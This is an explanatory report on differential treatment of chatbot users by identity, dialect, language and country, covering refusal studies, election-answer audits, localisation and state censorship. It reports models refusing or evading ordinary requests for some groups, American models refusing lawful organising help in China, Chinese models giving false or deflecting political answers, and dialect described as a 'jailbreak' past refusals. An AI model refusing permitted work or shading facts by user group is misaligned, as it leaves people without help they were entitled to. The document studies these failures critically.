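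The evidence for educated Iranians is inconsistent. In another part of the study, which adapted real biographies of doctoral students, Claude did worse for Iranians than for Americans or Chinese. On the misconception questions, it answered 75.8% correctly for an Iranian man and 72.3% for an Iranian woman, compared with 80.7% for an American man and 78.7% for an American woman. With the matched biographies, it did slightly better on the same questions for the highly educated Iranian than for the American. Each group had only one or two biographies, so differences in wording could easily account for a few points, but hardly for a gap of 22.

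Comparing users with a biography to users without one can also mislead. Llama 3 answered 88.7% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 77.0% for the highly educated Iranian and 67.4% for the highly educated American. Accuracy fell more for the American, so a tester who compared only the Iranian with no biography could wrongly infer discrimination against Iranians. The extra text seems to have interfered with this small model's answers. To show differential treatment, a tester should compare one biography with another.

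#### How realistic the biographies are

People rarely give a biography like Alexei's before asking about bombs. Language models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Alexei's biography also changes several things at once, since it is in broken English and mentions both a village and Russia. The matched Iranian and American biographies avoid much of this problem.

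The set-up has some basis in ordinary use, because chatbots such as ChatGPT can store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. A man who once mentioned his village while asking about a fishing licence could get worse answers months later, without knowing why or being able to compare his answers with other people's.

### Stating an identity and sounding like it

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared biographies with dialect in one experiment, using two newer open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. Each model was asked to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests opened with "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive" or the White or Singaporean equivalent. Others had no biography, but the instruction was written in African American English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or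 standard English.

The researchers conclude that stating an identity triggers refusals, while writing in dialect works as a "jailbreak" that avoids them. Qwen never refused, so this conclusion rests on Gemma alone. Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, only 38 were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. The table shows the number of evasions among roughly 2,200 requests of each kind.

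| Request | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no biography | 95 |
| African American English, no biography | 116 |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 |
| "I'm Black" | 630 |
| "I'm White" or "I'm Singaporean" | 848 for the two together |

Prompts in Singlish were refused less often than prompts in plain standard English. African American English lowered refusals only when compared with prompts that included a biography. It slightly raised them compared with plain standard English, so a Black user who hasn't mentioned his race gains nothing by writing in dialect. Most of the increase for users who said they were Black came from including any biography, since users who said they were White or Singaporean averaged about 424 evasive replies each. The remaining difference of roughly 200 replies depends on being Black, and it is large enough to take seriously.

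Many of these evasions probably reflect confusion rather than caution, since a request to respond to "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of" looks as if someone forgot to paste the rest. A user who gets such a reply still has to ask again, and Black users had to do so more often. But these confused replies are quite different from Claude's refusal to tell a villager about ovulation.

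The dialect text is also weak. Haq and Saldías wrote a single instruction in each dialect with help from a language model, and left the unfinished sentence in standard English. The African American English version includes "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response", which no native speaker would write. They did this to keep the requests comparable, and say that their findings concern a model's reaction to dialect signals rather than to real speakers. Lin and colleagues paid speakers to rewrite each problem, which costs more but shows much better how a model serves those speakers.

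Haq and Saldías also found that replies to dialect were slightly more negative in tone, and they worry that dialect speakers lose protection. In one of their examples, though, dialect speakers got the better answer. When users who said they were Black or Singaporean asked about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models mostly used vague phrases such as "legal trouble", but they told users who wrote in dialect that he had been convicted and gone to prison. A softened answer can serve users worse, even if the developer meant it kindly.

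### Experiments that found no difference

Some studies signal the user's identity through a name, which is a subtler cue than a biography. Wang and colleagues' 2025 study of library enquiries found no evidence that six models treated people differently by race. In *Responsible Intelligence in Practice*, Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) extended the method to public libraries. Three open-weight models answered requests such as how to upload a CV or recover an email password, and the researchers trained simple classifiers to guess the sender's race or sex from the words of the reply. The classifiers could not reliably guess race for any model, and could detect sex for only one, mainly from its greetings.

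This is reassuring, but the names were a weak signal of race. The researchers drew surnames at random and kept one for a given group if the race sampled for it matched, which allows surnames that few members of that group have. First names depended only on sex. Many of the supposedly Black senders may therefore have had names that suggest no particular race. A classifier that looks at common words could also miss a wrong instruction in an otherwise normal reply.

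The tasks were also harmless and familiar. Claude 3 Opus often refused foreigners on subjects such as weapons, drugs and anatomy, and a request for help with a CV would not have revealed those refusals. An experiment with clear cues and sensitive questions is more likely to detect any difference in treatment, while the library studies are better evidence of how users are treated in ordinary library enquiries.

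### When adapting to the user is good service

Some differences between answers are acceptable. A chatbot may reasonably use simpler words with Alexei, as a pharmacist may with someone who left school at twelve. It should still tell him which bombs release so much heat, or when ovulation occurs. On Hooker's account of impartiality, Alexei's schooling is relevant to how the system explains the answer but not to whether he gets one.

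*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that all of them assigned a higher probability to continuations in standard English, even after text in African American English. When the models had to choose between two continuations of dialect text, most still usually chose standard English, though Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time.

Whether that is bad service depends on the task. The woman who writes "My head be hurting" wants advice about painkillers, and most pharmacists would answer in their usual English. If the chatbot imitated her grammar, she might well feel mocked, just as Alexei might if it replied to him in broken English. But if she asked it to continue a story she had written in dialect, and it changed how her characters speak without telling her, it would spoil her work. When the task leaves the choice open, the system can ask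 her which she prefers.

In her case, the most important adjustment is to content rather than style. A good answer would infer from "be hurting" that the headaches recur, and ask how often she takes the tablets. A system that ignored her dialect in order to treat her like everyone else would miss this. For questions like hers, testers can list the facts and warnings a good answer should contain and count how many each user receives, however the system phrases them.

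## Studies of deployed chatbots and their users

Researchers choose the questions in laboratory tests. Chatbot users ask about other things in their own words, and the deployed product may search the web or follow its developer's hidden instructions. Studies of real conversations can therefore reveal differences that nobody thought to test for, but they are harder to interpret because people who write in different languages tend to want different things.

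Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, sorted 686,722 conversations from 2024 with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot by purpose. Schoolwork made up a larger share of use in poorer countries, and leisure a larger share in richer ones. Such differences can distort comparisons of average quality between languages. Suppose a chatbot is equally good in Swahili and English, and answers 95% of homework questions well but only 75% of medical ones. If homework makes up 80% of the Swahili requests and 40% of the English ones, and the rest are medical, the averages are 91% for Swahili and 83% for English, so Swahili speakers seem better served than English speakers. If the chatbot were instead eight points worse in Swahili on both kinds of question, the two averages would be equal and would hide the gap.

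Conversation logs also leave out people who gave up on the chatbot, and a Swahili speaker who writes in English appears in them as a user of English.

### Claude's values in twenty languages

Anthropic tried to correct for differences in what people ask. For *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, it sampled 309,815 conversations in which people had given Claude a task with no single right answer, such as advising on a new job. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of a model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) with one of the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

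Claude itself then labelled each conversation for which of 339 values it showed, such as encouragement or accuracy. Anthropic used a statistical technique to reduce these values to four axes, based on which ones tended to appear together. On one axis, a conversation sits nearer to "warmth" the more its warm values outweigh its rigorous ones. Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that Claude wouldn't look warmer in Hindi merely because Hindi speakers had asked about family or written warmly themselves. The table shows the languages in which Claude leaned furthest each way.

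| Axis | Furthest one way | Furthest the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth: Hindi and Arabic | Rigour: English and Russian |
| Deference or caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Brevity or depth | Brevity: Arabic | Depth: English |
| Execution or candour | Execution: Indonesian | Candour: Dutch |

Languages differed most on two axes. One ran from execution, meaning a polished, confident answer, to candour, meaning openness about uncertainty and mistakes. The other ran from warmth to rigour.

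English and Arabic fell on opposite sides of all four axes. English speakers got more warnings, corrections, explanations and admissions of doubt than Arabic speakers did. Warnings and corrections help make advice safe and accurate, though an Arabic speaker may well prefer a shorter and friendlier answer.

The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so most of the differences between conversations lie outside them, possibly including further differences between languages. The 15% is not the share of variation that language explains. Average differences can also be real but hard to notice. For example, Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth and Opus 4.6 leaned 0.10 towards rigour. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random Sonnet conversation would be warmer than a random Opus conversation only about 58% of the time.

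Claude may also have mislabelled ordinary politeness in Hindi as warmth, because the language builds respect into its pronouns and verbs. People fluent in both languages could check a sample of the labels.

#### One business plan in Hindi and Russian

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of two people who ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They may come away with different impressions of how good the plan is because Claude frames its assessment differently. If the plan were for a bakery and its sales forecast were far too high, the typical behaviours Anthropic describes suggest that Claude would be more likely to challenge the forecast and ask for evidence when replying in Russian, and more likely to praise the idea and express its doubts politely when replying in Hindi.

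If both replies include the warning that the forecast is too high and that she shouldn't borrow against it, they differ only in style. If the Hindi reply leaves out the warning, or gives it so gently that she borrows the money anyway, she has had worse service, however pleasant the reply was. The Russian speaker could also get the worse service, if the plan is sound and a blunt reply discourages him.

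Anthropic writes that it isn't yet sure how much of the variation is desirable. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, or its training may have worked less well in languages with less data, which would leave some communities worse served. The controls make the first explanation a little less reassuring. To the extent that they worked, they removed Claude's response to the values each user expressed, so the remaining variation is a response to the language, regardless of whether a particular Hindi speaker wanted encouragement.

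As with the headache question, researchers could settle part of this by counting what each reply includes. They could submit the same plan, with ten known flaws, in both languages, count how many flaws each reply mentions, and ask readers of each reply whether they would invest. If the counts and decisions were equal, only tone would remain in dispute, and speakers of the language are the best judges of that.

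### Election questions in English and Spanish

Omissions are easier to detect when the right answer to a question doesn't depend on the user's language. Arizona's voting deadlines, for example, are the same for everyone who votes there. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and online manipulation, tested six models on voting rules. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports the results.

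For each of ten US states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, such as whether one can vote by mail, and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims. They put every question to every model in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. They used each model's free default version with web search on. Seven analysts rated the models' answers to the ordinary questions against full answers that the researchers had compiled from official sources. An answer counted as incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

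Overall, 71% of the English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish answers. The difference is 16 percentage points, although it appears as "16 percent" in the summary and as 14 points in one passage. The table shows the rounded percentages for each model.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | under 64 |
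| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 |

Most of the drop came from omissions. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, but more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot, which lets someone vote while officials check their eligibility. When asked whether one can vote by mail, the models gave a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Literal translation also caused confusion, for instance between a polling place and a county election office. Outdated or false answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish.

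Spanish has plenty of digital text, so a shortage of it is a poor explanation for the gap. The models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages, which suggests that they often found the right kind of page but included less of its content in their Spanish answers. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that the gap won't close just because models improve. Gemini's results support this inference, since Gemini was only five points behind GPT-5.5 in English but at least 18 behind in Spanish. A buyer who compared only the English scores would have thought the two models almost interchangeable.

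The models rejected the false claims in 91% of the leading questions in English and 89% in Spanish, and seldom endorsed one. Most of these claims involved well-known controversies that journalists had already checked, so the result may not extend to new local rumours in Spanish. One in six Spanish replies to these questions gave no links to sources, compared with about 3% in English, which makes the Spanish replies harder for voters to check.

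This audit resembles real use more than an exam does, but no real voters took part. The researchers asked each question once and reached every model except Meta's through developer channels, which may lack safeguards that the public apps have. They chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where mistakes are more likely. The overall gap is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.5's drop is less certain because it amounts to 11 answers out of 150.

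Voters also compete, so parity matters here: if officials reject more Spanish speakers' ballots over missed steps, everyone else's votes count for slightly more.

### Who switches to English

A Spanish-speaking voter who also knows English could avoid much of this gap by asking in English, as many people do. But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that more than half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in a language other than English.

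The clearest sign of large-scale switching to English comes from the Bing Copilot data. The share of users who wrote mostly in English was generally below the share of the population who know English in Europe and the Americas, but above it in much of Asia and Africa. African languages hardly appeared, and languages in which models scored poorly on exams were rare even when they had many speakers, as Arabic does.

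Daepp and Slaughter connect this with poor service in those languages, but stress that their study can't show causes. There are at least two other explanations. Early users in poorer countries were probably better educated than their neighbours, and so more likely to know English. Schoolwork was also the main use there, and in countries such as Tanzania and Nigeria it is often set in English.

Smaller studies show individual choices more clearly. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar et al., 2026) surveyed 42 students, most of them from Curaçao or Aruba, where people commonly use four languages. With friends, 83% mostly spoke Papiamentu, the local creole, and at university 60% mostly used Dutch. With AI, 67% mostly used English, though it wasn't the most used language in any other part of their lives. The students also chatted with a bot that opened in English but told them to use any language.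 One wrote in Papiamentu, got a reply in Spanish, and switched to English to tell it "Speak Papiamentu!"

According to Bush and colleagues, a study by Choi and colleagues found that some multilingual users of conversational agents avoid a language because they expect the system to handle it badly. This habit may persist after systems improve. In a survey for *RealityTest* (2026), most people whose main language was Hindi reported using AI in English, though the best models now do almost as well on exams in Hindi. Developers could correct outdated expectations with little effort by telling users which languages their systems handle well.

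Switching to English to avoid worse service is easiest for people with the most schooling, and some users can't do it at all. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian speakers. Among those who used chatbots, 95% used Italian and 52% used English. Graduates were more likely to use English than everyone else (57% compared with 38%). Some respondents thought English gave more reliable answers. Of the 529 who commented on their choice of language, 26 used almost only Italian because they knew no other language well enough, and felt held back by this. The respondents volunteered and were unusually well educated, so the share of Italians who can't switch is probably larger than the survey suggests.

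There is less evidence about people who stop using AI altogether. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that adoption is 20% lower in countries where low-resource languages predominate than income, internet access and demographics would predict. That comparison between countries can't show why any particular person stayed away. *Mind the Gap!* provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which people who had written charity advertisements with an AI assistant in Spanish then used the assistant less in English. A disappointing answer in one language may therefore also lead bilingual users to use AI less in their other language, even if it would serve them better there.

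### What switching costs

Switching to English helps users only if the system's advantage in English is greater than what they lose by writing in a language they know less well. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured part of that loss. They took Chinese speakers' real requests for writing help and had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency, from very poor to excellent. 34 open-weight models answered a sample of 5,000 versions, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

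The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they answered less fluent requests worse. Each step up a four-level scale for one aspect of fluency was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points, so going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Using a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

Grammar seems to matter least. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, those with better grammar got slightly worse answers, while fuller content still helped. That makes sense, because a model can easily correct "he go yesterday" but can't supply a detail the user left out because they lacked the words. The artificial translations may exaggerate or miss what real learners do. The study also didn't compare the English requests with the Chinese originals, so it can't show whether these users would have got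 better answers by writing in Chinese.

Switching to English can also lose local knowledge. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of practical tasks set in particular cultures, accuracy was about 8% lower when researchers translated the questions into English than when they kept the original language. A student who asks in English about a Curaçao recipe may get a worse answer for the same reason.

A chatbot can be hard to use in a foreign language even when its answers are good. In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), a very small study, three workers struggled to write detailed requests in English and could express their feelings more easily in their own languages. Four participants said they could communicate well in English despite knowing little of it, and several were surprised at how much the chatbot understood from short or broken sentences.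 One worker had trouble with the English vocabulary in the replies. Such trouble matters little in a friendly chat, but someone who switches to English to ask about a dose of medicine has to understand the answer.

One worker had trouble with the English vocabulary in the replies. That matters little in a friendly chat, but someone who switches to English to ask about a dose of medicine has to understand the answer.

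## Different content rules for different countries

Laws, government requests and company decisions cause some chatbots to leave things out of their answers depending on the user's country. A Spanish speaker in Arizona may get a fuller answer by switching to English, but switching languages does much less for someone affected by these country-based omissions.

### Four reasons why answers differ by country

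The correct answer sometimes depends on the country. A tenant who wants to move out must usually give two months' notice in England and about three in Germany. England's rule changed in May 2026, so a model trained on older text may still give the previous figure, usually one month. A Turkish speaker renting in Berlin needs an answer in Turkish that gives the German figure.

Local law may also forbid some content. Denying the Holocaust in public is a crime in Germany, so a company has good reason to stop its chatbot from writing a leaflet that denies it. The leaflet would be legal in the United States, although a company could still have its chatbot decline to write it.

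A government may want a chatbot to give its preferred account of events. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI group whose chairman is the president's brother, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. An anonymous person who had worked on the project said the country hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but the details were not final.

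Finally, a company may withhold its service from a whole country, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT in Iran. The Iranian in Toronto who asks about paracetamol might get a curt answer, but her mother in Tehran would get none unless she disguised her location.

Some laws fall under two of these headings. Russia's 2022 law against "false information" about its army, for example, both forbids content and enforces the government's account of the war.

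### What governments forbid and demand

China has some of the most detailed rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in China. Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also requires companies to prevent discrimination by nationality, country or region. The regulators evidently saw no conflict between the two requirements, perhaps because the restrictions apply equally to everyone in China.

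In China, companies censor their own chatbots under regulators' supervision. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before releasing a chatbot that could sway public opinion. Regulators recorded 238 such filings in 2024. In a campaign from April to July 2025, they had companies tighten their filters and reported that some had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

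The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, gives more detail. The 2024 guidance it builds on required a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions but no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer, so regulators test for over-refusal too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that published an English translation, thinks it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely. CSET also notes that a draft companion standard on labelling training data treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety.

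These rules have changed little in 2026. In January, a revised Cybersecurity Law added general provisions on AI ethics and supervision, according to Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out*. In September, the Supreme People's Court told judges how to apply existing laws to AI disputes, but Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) reported in December that China still had no dedicated national AI law.

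European governments restrict chatbots mostly through laws they wrote for people and publishers. In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus. Paris prosecutors added the post to their existing investigation of Musk's social network X, where it appeared.

EU privacy law can also keep true information out of search results. People may ask a search engine to stop listing outdated or irrelevant pages about them, and in 2019 the European Court of Justice ruled that Google did not have to do this worldwide. A search for someone's name may therefore turn up an old bankruptcy in New York but not in Paris. The same body of law also protects people from falsehoods. In 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's regulator because ChatGPT had falsely said he murdered two of his sons.

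Some authorities have blocked chatbots entirely or in part. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, which also acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. In July 2025, a court in Ankara ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after it generated insults about President Erdoğan. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women without their consent. Both countries restored access within weeks, after promises of better safeguards. Indonesia and Malaysia had a much better reason for their blocks than the Turkish court did, even if the orders look alike.

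Elected governments also press developers over political answers. In February 2024 an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law after its Gemini chatbot gave an unwelcome reply about whether Narendra Modi is a fascist. The government then told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models, but dropped the demand within weeks. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, by which he meant, among other things, free of "woke" ideas. His order covers what the government buys, not what citizens may read, so it is much weaker than China's controls. But a developer might well change its model for everyone to win a government contract.

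### Countries and owners that companies exclude

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries where they offer their services. Neither list has included China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software developers who tried to reach its models from unsupported countries. China itself has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported places such as China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore therefore can't buy access to Claude, but a Chinese citizen there can use it. The restriction is based on who controls the customer, so it doesn't discriminate against users by nationality, although the firm's employees may reasonably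 feel that it comes close.

Sanctions explain only some of the exclusions. American law heavily restricts business with Iran, but it doesn't forbid companies to offer a chatbot to the general public in China. The companies' own security concerns and China's licensing rules matter more there.

The argument that a developer's role requires equal service gives little support to people in excluded countries. It relies on the company having invited people to use its assistant, and OpenAI has never invited the mother in Tehran. Although she gets the worst service of anyone in the paracetamol example, she has the weakest complaint under this argument. If she has a claim, it must have another basis, such as a general duty to help people when the burden is small, or an objection to the sanctions themselves.

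### OpenAI's policy on local versions

On the day Albergotti's article appeared, OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), its policy on localisation, or adapting a system to one country. Under the policy, a local version of ChatGPT may use a different language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response will state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT will also mark anything it has added.

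OpenAI's first pilot, a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum, raises few difficulties. A version for a country where some subjects are illegal would raise more. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates local law.

Such messages are useful because a user who sees one knows that there is something to look for and that her government is the reason she can't see it. Without one, she may think the answer is complete. Google tried something similar in 2006, when it opened a censored search engine in China and told users when it had removed results.

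But telling users about an omission does not restore the missing facts. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT for the history of her city, and the law forbids any mention of a massacre there. ChatGPT describes the old walls, the textile industry and the new railway, then says it has left out material about public order for legal reasons. Every sentence is true, but the omission has changed the balance of facts, which OpenAI says localisation cannot do. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec stated this exception more openly, saying that localisation should never override its more binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy leaves out those words but still provides for legal omissions.

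The promises about facts and flags also apply only to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow them but doesn't require it. A ChatGPT for the Emirati government's own use may well fall outside them. It would still have to respect the "red lines" OpenAI applies everywhere, which rule out persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and the erosion of civic participation. A chatbot that puts the monarchy's view to civil servants might or might not count as manipulation. Albergotti reported that the global version of ChatGPT would remain available in the Emirates, so people there would at least have an alternative.

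It is also unclear what counts as a legal requirement. A published statute surely does, but a minister's phone call or a vague ban on harming national unity is more doubtful. OpenAI did not say it would contest such demands or publish a count of omissions by country. Google has reported governments' removal requests for years. Without a similar report from OpenAI, users see only the notices in their own conversations, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a government is demanding more each year.

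### How models handle Chinese politics

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics, including protests, dissidents and web pages the Chinese government had blocked, to nine models from 2023 and 2025, four of them Chinese. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, and DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

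Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. Pan and Xu treat such errors as signs of censorship. Ignorance could explain them in a weak model, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek's result well, because DeepSeek was the newest and most capable of the four Chinese models and still had the highest error rate.

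The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which also suggests that lack of ability was not the main cause. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 measures, but it also came out of a university. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove the regulations caused the refusals.

A stricter experiment, in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested models on requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as criticising a policy or organising a petition. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table shows the percentage of English requests that the models refused outright.

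| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. It declined the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels, a difference that general caution can't explain.

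The Chinese models also restricted organising more than criticism, refusing 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government and 42% of requests to criticise one. This fits earlier research on Chinese censors, who often tolerated complaints but removed posts that could bring people together. The models still refused many requests for criticism, although most could distinguish criticism from organising when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests.

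The American models deserve more attention than the study gives them. Almost all of their refusals concerned organising in China, and the published percentages imply that they refused about 44% of those requests. The refusals may have been meant to protect the user from arrest, which is a real danger. But someone in Shanghai who has already weighed that risk gets less help than someone in Atlanta, and no Chinese law requires an American company to refuse her.

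Liu and colleagues compared how Chinese and American models treated political and non-political harmful requests and found no reliable difference. The gap between the two groups of models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests, but with only eight models this could easily be chance, and the difference vanished when they left out two permissive American models. This doesn't contradict Pan and Xu, who asked models for information. Liu and colleagues' requests included help with rigging elections and planning coups, which a cautious model from any country might refuse.

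Whether a user can avoid the restrictions by changing language depends on the model and on what she wants. Pan and Xu found that models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but that a model's origin mattered far more. NIST, a US government agency, found a much larger language effect in its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. The model's answers matched about 26% of a list of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In an earlier evaluation, NIST found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did. NIST belongs to the government of China's main rival in AI and chose the list, so independent replication would be valuable. However, any bias from this would not easily explain the differences between languages within one model.

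Tests that count only refusals can miss much of the restriction in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign places fell to about 20 points, from 62 in English. However, the models deflected 23% of the political requests, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English. A deflection is also harder for users to recognise than a refusal, so it is less like OpenAI's flags.

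### One model, many political answers

A model can also give different political answers in different languages without any government having asked for it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Half the statements favoured Russia's side and half Ukraine's. The score is

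balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones

on a scale from −100 to 100. It was negative in every language, so the models always leaned towards Ukraine. But it ranged from −70 in Ukrainian to −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, which people speak in the Central African Republic.

Chupilkin then matched languages to countries. The models leaned less towards Ukraine in the languages of countries where more people viewed Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). They leaned more towards Ukraine in the languages of countries that gave more aid relative to their economies (−0.71, negative because a lower balance favours Ukraine). He suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, though he did not trace any.

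Part of the pattern could arise because models understand some languages less well than others. If a model has a balance of −60 when it understands the statements, but misunderstands half of them in some language and gives those a neutral 50, its balance in that language would be −30. That is about the same as in Sango, and it wouldn't require any sympathy for Russia. Differences in understanding could also produce some of the correlation, because many of the languages with plenty of digital text are European and European countries give much of the aid. They can't explain the 25-point difference between Ukrainian and Russian, since models handle Russian very well.

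Models also describe politicians differently depending on the language used. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models in late 2024 to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's supporters, and answers in Russian were more critical of the West. Results also varied with the country where a model was made. The first step gave no sign that the models' politics were being studied, so the design is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is. However, a model may not detect bias in its description if its rating has the same bias.

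Government control over the press can affect models through the text they learn from. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched large collections of web text for articles by state media. These made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025 but 17.8% of Uyghur and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in a multilingual collection. In both languages, nearly 60% of the state-media pages came from government-controlled outlets. But state media are not always propaganda. They supplied 7.0% of Hausa pages, nearly all from editorially independent broadcasters.

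State media can also change answers when a chatbot searches for sources. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media and asked about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. A reader in Nairobi could therefore get the Russian government's view of Crimea from an American chatbot, even if no rule in Kenya, Russia or the United States required it.

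Developers can filter such text, but then they have to decide what to remove. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, argues that Russian-language pages on subjects such as LGBT rights reflect the state's view because Russian law suppresses other views. The model's developers therefore filter Russian text more strictly. That seems reasonable, but a Russian speaker in Riga should be able to find out what they removed, just as she should when a government removes text.

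### Can an official apply a censorship law impartially?

An official who applies her country's law to everyone can be impartial even if she dislikes the law. A German judge who convicts Holocaust deniers of every party is impartial between them, and so is a clerk who withholds the same files from all applicants. On Hooker's account, an official need only be guided by the distinctions in the rule to be impartial. A chatbot that leaves out the same material for everyone in a country meets this standard.

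There is also a case for letting communities make their own rules. Germany's ban on Holocaust denial reflects its history, and an American company has no obvious right to replace it with American ideas about free speech. Local rules let people who disagree about privacy, blasphemy or insults each live under laws they find tolerable, which would be impossible if a few developers set one standard for the world. Anyone who objects to Californian engineers deciding what good service is in Tanzania should take this argument seriously.

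But impartial application doesn't make a rule fair. A clerk who withholds evidence of official corruption from all citizens treats them equally but still favours the officials. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". The later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions on this right only if they are set out in law and necessary for aims such as protecting other people's rights, national security or public health. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

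The appeal to self-government also works only where people can govern themselves. A German can read about the Holocaust in as much detail as she likes, publish an article against the ban on denying it, and vote for a party that would repeal the ban. A Chinese citizen whose chatbot won't discuss censorship or help her criticise it or organise a petition can do much less to change the rule, so one can't infer from her silence that her community has chosen it.

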